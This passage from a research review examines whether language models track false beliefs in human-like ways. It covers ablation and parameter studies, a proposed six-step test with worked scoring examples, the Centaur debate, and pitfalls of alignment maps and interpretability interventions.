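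A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), found even less evidence of machinery specific to minds. It tested 11 language models, including Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on ToMi, OpenToM and FANToM. Across the models, zeroing the theory-of-mind units did not lower scores significantly more than zeroing random units or the units that had responded least. Zeroing units chosen for their response to hard arithmetic lowered theory-of-mind scores more than zeroing the theory-of-mind units did. Twenty stories may be too few to identify the right units, since a model can have over 100,000 units and many will respond differently to two small sets of stories by chance.

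Wu, Guo and colleagues (*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, 2025) studied parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, instead of activations. They estimated which parameters most affected a model's answers to false-belief stories and their controls. From this set they removed the parameters that also mattered for predicting ordinary text, and they replaced the rest of the set with an average value. Changing about 0.001% of a model's parameters in this way lowered most models' scores. For example, Llama-3-8B's score on Kosinski's tasks fell from 62% to 49%, while random changes had no such effect.

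These parameters aren't specific to minds. Changing them also made models worse at repeating a text they had just read and, in most cases, at MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to rotary position embedding, the method many transformers use to represent how far apart two words are. Jamba, a model that doesn't use this method, scored slightly higher after the change. The researchers tried a range of settings and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind scores most, so they probably overestimated the drops.

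After the change, Llama-3-8B-Instruct seems to have become more likely to follow a container's label regardless of what the character had seen. Its accuracy fell from 41% to 17% when the character had looked inside an open container, but rose from 87.5% to 96% on false-belief stories about mislabelled containers. So the errors don't look like a loss of the ability to attribute false beliefs, either.

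### Do the findings conflict?

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Sahin and colleagues looked for attention heads that serve the same function for beliefs and photographs, while the localiser subtracts the response to photographs from the response to beliefs, which should cancel out any machinery that responds equally to both. The remaining units could be specific to minds, or they could just respond to words that are more common in stories about people. The harm caused by zeroing these units in four models is therefore compatible with a shared divergence signal.

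The parameter study fits the idea of general machinery quite well. A model has to find the right earlier words to retrieve "Elm Avenue" instead of "Juniper Lane", and damage to its handling of position would make that harder. But Wu and colleagues didn't include photograph stories, so we can't tell from their results whether the parameters matter more for beliefs than for other records.

### What shared machinery would mean

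If later work confirms that models treat an outdated belief much like an outdated photograph, brain research offers one reason to think this isn't human-like mindreading. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which activity in the right temporoparietal junction reflected what someone else was thought to know, whether or not it was true. Qwen's divergence heads do nearly the opposite, since they signal whether a record is out of date but carry little information about its contents.

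Another reason is that a belief can be false without being out of date. If someone wrongly tells Sally that Anne has put the marble in a drawer, Sally's belief matches neither the marble's old location nor its current one. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes memo, a programming language for modelling such cases, which has a special `thinks` statement. In its example, a friend sees a candy box that contains a pencil. With `thinks`, the program represents the friend's belief separately from the observer's knowledge and predicts that the friend will guess "candy". A version without `thinks` can only give the friend the observer's own knowledge, so it predicts "pencil", as three-year-olds do. A signal meaning "use the old value" can't replace `thinks` here, because the box may never have contained candy.

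On the other hand, any reasoner needs general abilities to pass a false-belief task, including language and a memory for events. *The neuroscience of theory of mind* (2006) therefore examines whether people also use something specific to minds. Some patients failed with both beliefs and photographs, which suggests that people may not use anything specific to minds for the step of handling an outdated record. If so, sharing this step across domains makes a model more like people.

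Brain regions are also a poor guide to procedures. Two regions could carry out the same procedure, one for beliefs and one for photographs, while a transformer uses one set of heads for both. That difference would matter in a comparison of anatomy, but for computation matching, only the procedure has to be the same. So mindreading may be distinctive because of how the general parts connect to knowledge about people. Unlike a photograph, Alice can act on her outdated belief, ask someone where the truck went, or decide that she no longer wants tacos.

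The shared heads are therefore weak evidence against human-like mindreading. They do show that success on a simple false-belief story needn't depend on anything specific to minds. A harder story could include both a false belief and an outdated photograph. For example, Alice sees the truck on Elm Avenue, a photographer takes a picture of it on Juniper Lane, and it then moves to Oak Street. The model can't choose between "Elm" and "Juniper" using only a signal that a record is out of date, because both records are. Sahin and colleagues suggest similar tests, with at least three possible answers or with two characters who believe different things.

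## How could a model's belief changes be matched to the human pattern, and the match scored?

Researchers have mostly studied people's judgments about beliefs and the workings of language models in separate experiments. To measure cognitive fidelity, they would have to describe how people's judgments about Sally change as her story unfolds, find the corresponding changes inside a model, and check that the model uses them. They have tried most of these steps separately, but no published study seems to combine them all.

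### A test in six steps

1. Choose a human schema and some rivals. Write each one as a program that gives the probability of every possible belief after each event in a story.
2. Ask people for graded judgments after each event, such as how likely it is that Sally thinks the marble is in the box. Keep the human schema only if it predicts these judgments better than its rivals do.
3. Write pairs of stories that differ in one variable, such as whether Sally saw the marble move.
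4. Use some of the pairs to find activations in the model that correspond to the schema's variables.
5. In the remaining pairs, swap those activations between the two stories and compare the model's answers with each schema's predictions.
6. Repeat the test with new kinds of story, without fitting anything again.

For the first step, Hu and colleagues suggest starting from existing cognitive models, such as inverse planning, because researchers can use these to identify which variables to look for. The rival explanations should include rules that don't involve minds, since a language model may be following one.

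In the second step, people who have to say what Sally thinks after every sentence will start watching for changes in her belief, which they might not do otherwise. This doesn't happen with a model if each question comes in a separate run, because nothing carries over between runs. Researchers could avoid the problem with people by stopping each participant at only one point in the story, but they would then learn how the average judgment changes, not how any one person's does.

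A new domain should change a problem's surface details but keep its principle. Hu and colleagues give an example from AGENT, a benchmark about goals and effort. A model may learn from scenes in which someone crosses a bridge to avoid walking around a pit, and then be tested on scenes in which someone goes through a hole in a barrier.

| Step | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
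| Schema and rivals | Baker and colleagues compared a Bayesian model with three simpler ones | Rivals that include the shortcuts language models use |
| Graded judgments | Baker and colleagues collected ratings of desires and beliefs | Ratings after each event in a written story |
| Story pairs | Prakash et al. and Steele and colleagues changed who saw what | Pairs with several events, or with different desires |
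| Variables in the model | Prakash et al. and Steele and colleagues located several | Desires, costs and degrees of belief |
| Interventions | The same two studies | Predictions from a schema fitted to people |
| New domains | Steele and colleagues changed the wording and used materials instead of colours | A whole human schema tested across domains |

The work on story pairs and interventions is the most advanced, although the stories are very simple. The biggest gap is the lack of a connection between the human and model halves of the test. Prakash et al. derived their procedure from the logic of the task rather than from people's judgments. Their results help explain how a model gets the right answers, but they don't show whether it changes its answers when people would, or by as much.

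### Scoring the cases that tell schemas apart

In this invented example, the human schema is that Sally thinks the marble is where she last saw it. The rival rule is to name the last place mentioned in the text, regardless of Sally. Researchers take a story in which Sally is away when Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box, and copy in activations from a version in which Sally watches through the window. If the swap works as expected under the human schema, the model's answer should now be that Sally thinks the marble is in the box.

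This result is informative only if the story's wording makes the two schemas give different answers. If Anne "took the marble out of the basket and put it in the box", the rule also gives "box". If she "put the marble in the box and closed the basket", the rule gives "basket" instead.

Suppose the researchers carry out 200 interventions, and the schemas disagree in 40 of them.

| | Interventions | Model follows human schema | Model follows rule |
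|---|---|---|---|
| Schemas agree | 160 | 150 | 150 |
| Schemas disagree | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| Total | 200 | 176 (0.88) | 164 (0.82) |

The human schema has an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.88, but the rule scores almost as high, at 0.82, because the same 150 answers count in favour of both. In the 40 cases where their predictions differ, the human schema scores 0.65 and the rule 0.35. The model therefore matches the rule instead of the human schema in over a third of those cases.

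Forty cases are also too few. If they are independent, 26 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 78%, so the model might have no preference for the human schema. With 400 cases and the same 65% rate, the range would be about 60% to 70%. Stories from one template tend to give the same result, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

Different models could also score 0.65 for different reasons. One might mix the two procedures in every story, while another might follow the human schema in short stories and the rule in long ones. Researchers should therefore report the score for each type of story. They should also include a third container, because with only two, every answer in these 40 cases has to fit one schema or the other. An answer that fits neither would suggest that the list of rivals is incomplete.

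People may not follow the human schema every time either. Researchers can't swap activations in people, but they can give people the version in which Sally watches through the window and count how many of their answers follow the schema. If only 85% did, it would be unfair to expect 100% from the model.

### Same answer, different change

A model can give the same final answer as people but change its estimate by a different amount. Suppose Sally is still outside when a friend tells her that Anne has been tidying up. After this hint, people raise their estimate of the chance that Sally believes the marble is in the box from 20% to 70%, while the model raises its estimate from 20% to 95%. If the question allows only "basket" or "box", both will answer "basket" before the hint and "box" after it, so a test with an answer key will give them the same marks.

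The difference is clearer in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The hint multiplies people's odds by about nine, from 0.25 to about 2.3. The model's odds rise from 0.25 to 19, a factor of 76, so it gives the hint about eight times as much weight as people do.

Another model might go from 50% to 90%. Its odds also rise by a factor of nine, so it weighs the hint as people do but starts from a different estimate, or prior in Bayesian terms. The model that reached 95% differs in how strongly it takes the hint as evidence. Comparing only the final probabilities would confuse these two differences.

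One possible score for belief transitions compares these changes directly. Let $\Delta h_t$ be the change in the logarithm of people's odds after event $t$, and let $\Delta m_t$ be the change for the model. For a story with $T$ events, the average error is

$$E = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\Delta m_t - \Delta h_t\right|$$

For the hint, $\Delta h$ is about 2.2 and $\Delta m$ is about 4.3, so the error is 2.1. A perfect match would give 0.

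The score also includes events that Sally misses. When Anne moves the marble unseen, an ideal reasoner's estimate of Sally's belief stays the same. People may shift slightly towards the box because they know the marble is there, and a faithful model should show the same small shift. Odds become extreme near 0 and 1, so a rating of 99% instead of 98% can affect the score more than it should. Researchers would need to set limits on the ratings before they look at the results.

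### What each score can miss

Correlation with people's average ratings is an easy score to calculate, but it needs a ceiling. People disagree, and an average from a limited number of them contains some noise that no model could predict. Researchers can estimate the ceiling by dividing the participants into two random halves and correlating the halves' average ratings. If that correlation is $r$, standard formulas give the reliability $R$ of the whole group's average and the highest correlation that a perfect model could expect:

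$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}, \qquad r_{\max} = \sqrt{R}$$

If the halves correlate at 0.72, the ceiling is about 0.91, and a model at 0.85 is close to it. If the halves correlate at 0.95, the ceiling is about 0.99, and the same model has more room to improve. The best models in the collider study by Dettki and colleagues levelled off at about 0.85, and a ceiling of this kind would help to interpret that figure. (Dettki and colleagues used rank correlations, for which the formulas are only approximate.)

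A model's ratings can differ greatly from people's even when the correlation between them reaches the ceiling. A rank correlation ignores how far apart the ratings are, so it can't distinguish between a rise from 20% to 70% and one from 20% to 95%. The average human rating may also match no individual participant's, for example if half the participants track Sally's belief and half name the marble's real location.

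Fit on held-out cases is a stricter test of whether one schema describes a reasoner. Dettki and colleagues used it for causal judgments, and Sohail and colleagues used a related measure to compare strategies in games. But a schema can fit two reasoners well with different parameter values, as it did for the students and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose fitted causal strengths and leaks differed. To score how closely a model matches people, researchers could fit the schema to people's answers and then use the same parameter values to predict the model's.

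Interchange intervention accuracy tests the model's activations as well as its answers, but a high score may come mostly from cases where the rival schemas agree. Researchers could also apply the transition score to the probabilities before and after each swap, instead of recording only the final answer.

A fourth approach compares which stories a model and people treat as similar. Researchers measure how far apart the model's activations are for every pair of stories, do the same with people's ratings or brain activity, and correlate the two sets of distances. They don't need to know the human schema to do this, but the correlation may reflect something irrelevant. For example, two stories could be close together for both the model and people just because both are set in a kitchen.

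Researchers also map brain recordings directly onto a model's features. They usually use linear regression, which some neuroscientists think allows too many matches and others think misses real ones (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). As with a probe, a good match doesn't show that either system uses the information.

Researchers can also compare how much processing a problem takes in models and in people. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported that the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought predicts how long people take on the same problems. Jennifer Hu, Michael Lepori and Michael Franke found that changes in a model's preferred answer from one layer to the next help predict measures of human processing, beyond what its final probabilities predict. In the Sally story, researchers could check whether a model leans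 towards "box" in its early layers and then switches to "basket", and whether it does so most in the stories that people answer slowly.

Similar effort doesn't establish a similar procedure, though. Multiplying large numbers takes longer than multiplying small ones whether someone uses long multiplication or repeated addition. A developer can also train a model to produce longer or shorter chains of thought.

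No single score covers all of this, and an average would hide the most useful information. Suppose a model's ratings correlate with people's almost up to the ceiling, but the model follows the human schema in only 35% of the diagnostic interventions. It would predict people's answers well without showing how they reach them.

### The debate over Centaur

The dispute over a model called Centaur is about this difference. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an open language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments in text form with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing cognitive models did. It also did well when an experiment's cover story or structure was changed. The researchers presented it as a model of human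 cognition in general.

Critics object mainly to that description. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to being a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. We may also learn little about human minds in particular from its success, since a system like this would probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people.

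*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related objection that the comparison with people rests mainly on outputs. If only outputs count, a system that thinks and one that doesn't could get the same score. The paper also argues that Centaur's supporters assume, without defending it, functionalism, which is roughly the view that a mental process is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of.

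The objection about outputs is strong, and Centaur's training makes it stronger. Centaur learned from millions of people's choices in experiments like these, while most language models have to match those choices without such practice. Centaur also predicts choices that weren't in its training data, even in altered experiments. This counts against simple memorisation, but many procedures could generalise that far.

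Centaur can still be useful for studying cognition. If it predicts people's choices much better than the best theory does, the theory leaves out something predictable. Its weights are also public, so researchers could look inside it for the variables of a human schema and test them with interventions. Until they do, Centaur is evidence only that a model can match human behaviour.

### A flexible enough map can fit any procedure

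Looking inside a model also has problems. To test a schema, researchers need an alignment map, a function that redescribes the network's activations so that one part of the new description can stand for "what Sally saw". Many studies use linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't do much computation with them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the map doesn't have to be linear.

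Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any procedure for the task, there is provably a map that aligns the two. The main assumptions are that the network gives the right answers, that each layer keeps enough information to tell different inputs apart, and that the network is large enough to hold the procedure's variables. If the map is unrestricted, a successful alignment is therefore no evidence of which procedure the network uses.

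Their experiments suggest that this is also a problem in practice. In one, a language model had to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The researchers tested whether models could be aligned with a procedure that finds the repeated name and gives the other one. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in untrained networks with random weights. The two smallest trained models couldn't do the task either, but the researchers could still align them with the procedure.

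This is possible because a random network's activations still contain the text in scrambled form. A flexible map can unscramble the text, compute the answer itself, and set the activations so that the network produces that answer. A complex probe can also compute the answer itself.

Sutter and colleagues also found possible ways to detect the problem. The map had low accuracy on test texts with names that weren't in the texts used to fit it. In a model with 410 million parameters, a flexible map with eight layers worked almost perfectly at every stage of training. A linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. They find this suggestive, but say they can't formally justify preferring the linear map on these grounds.

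Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but still defend the method. In their view, a complicated map shows that a network implements a procedure in a minimal sense, because researchers can use the map to control the network. That doesn't mean the procedure explains much, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in cases that researchers didn't use to find the map.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. One explanation of how the child does this is that the child compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results. If the child can also tell up from down, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was too general. They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which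 variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task.

As one safeguard, researchers could fit the map on belief stories about marbles and test it on belief stories about trucks, with new names and places. They could also run the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the trained model follows the human schema in 65% of the telling cases and the random copy does so in 60%, most of the score comes from the map.

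Steele and colleagues already use some safeguards. They allow only linear maps, compare every effect with that of random directions, and test on items they didn't use to find the directions. Before testing two more model families, they also set a limit on how much of one router's function the other could perform and still count as separate.

Even so, linear maps may not suit every system. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on these maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. If researchers fail to find a human variable in a model, the model may lack it or may store it in a form the map can't capture.

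### Several procedures can fit one network

A simple map doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), in which Méloux, Maniu and colleagues found that many procedures can align with the same network.

In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a circuit for the task with shapes and faces stores only whether the shapes match and what the final answer is. It never compares the faces separately. But those two results together determine whether the faces match, so a suitable map can make the circuit look as if it had compared them.

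The same could happen with Sally. Suppose a model stores where the marble is and whether Sally has missed something, much like the divergence signal in Qwen. With only a basket and a box, these two facts are enough to work out where she thinks the marble is, so a map could find "Sally's belief" in a model that has no separate record of it. With three containers, knowing that Sally is wrong isn't enough to work out which of the other two she thinks the marble is in. Researchers can then tell the two procedures apart by swapping the supposed belief and checking whether the model can be made to name either of those two containers.

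This won't exclude every alternative, but a comparison with people only has to distinguish the human schema from alternatives that would produce different behavior in cases people care about. The greater danger is that the model uses a procedure nobody has thought of.

Researchers are working on ways to find a model's procedure without first proposing one. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) describes a method for systems in which many small parts do similar jobs, as neurons often seem to. The paper tests it on simulated systems with known structure and on a network that does arithmetic. If the method worked on a large language model reading a story, it might suggest rival procedures that no psychologist would think of.

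### When a swap creates its own effect

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how interventions can mislead, even with a linear map, when researchers swap only one direction within a set of activations instead of the whole set.

A simplified version needs only two numbers. The first differs between stories but has no effect on the answer. The second could change the answer, but it is zero in both stories, so the model doesn't normally use it.

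| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Sally sees the move | 1 | 0 |
| Sally is away | −1 | 0 |
| Sally is away, after swapping the diagonal direction | 0 | 1 |

The researchers choose a diagonal direction that mixes the two numbers equally. In the story where Sally is away, they replace the component along this diagonal with the one from the other story. The swap adds 1 to both numbers, turning (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second number is now active, and the answer may change as the schema predicts, but through a route that the model used in neither story.

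Makelov and colleagues found this in a real model on the task with the two names. A direction in one feed-forward layer seemed to carry the position of a name, although earlier work indicated that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They found similar cases when a model recalls facts. They think the problem is less likely when researchers make the swap in the residual stream, and they show an example of the method working there.

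Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions, but agree that the examples have helped the field.

Whoever is right about the definition, researchers can check an effect by swapping the whole vector too. In the two-number example, swapping both numbers would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged, so an effect that appears only when researchers swap the diagonal is suspicious. In the experiment with beer and coffee, Prakash et al. swapped whole vectors in the residual stream and also swapped only selected directions within them, and the answers changed in the same way. Researchers can also remove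 a direction without inserting anything. When Steele and colleagues did this with their routers, accuracy collapsed, which shouldn't happen if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

### Closed models and hidden human processes

Researchers can't carry out the fourth and fifth steps on a model whose weights are private, which rules out most of the strongest commercial models. They can still compare such a model's answers with people's after each event and fit rival strategies to its choices. Steele and colleagues could study only the answers of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which correctly answered every question about what Carol saw. Researchers can't tell from these perfect scores whether the two models use the slot and router found in smaller ones.

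Results from an open model may not hold for a closed one, because models with similar scores can work differently. Companies could instead run the interventions on their own models and publish the results, or let outside researchers run them without releasing the weights.

The lack of data on people's own processes is harder to overcome. Geiger and colleagues begin their paper by imagining unlimited freedom to record and change a brain's activity. Researchers nearly have that freedom with open language models, but far less of it with people. They can edit the story a person reads, but they can't make that person's brain represent "Sally saw the move" while the person reads that she was away. Researchers can therefore test a model's process directly by intervening on it, but they have to infer the human process from answers, response times, eye movements, brain scans and the effects of brain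 injury.

A positive result can be no stronger than the evidence for the human schema. Suppose inverse planning and a simulation account predict people's ratings equally well, and the model follows inverse planning. Then the model's computations are human-like only if people use inverse planning too.

Negative results depend less on knowing which schema people use. If researchers test every schema that still fits the human data, and the model departs from all of them in the diagnostic cases, they can conclude that its process differs from the human one. The conclusion would fail only if people use a schema that nobody has tested, or if the alignment map missed the relevant activations. Better data on people would help with the first problem. For example, response times after each event could show whether readers update their view of what Sally believes when she hears the news or wait until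 someone asks about it.
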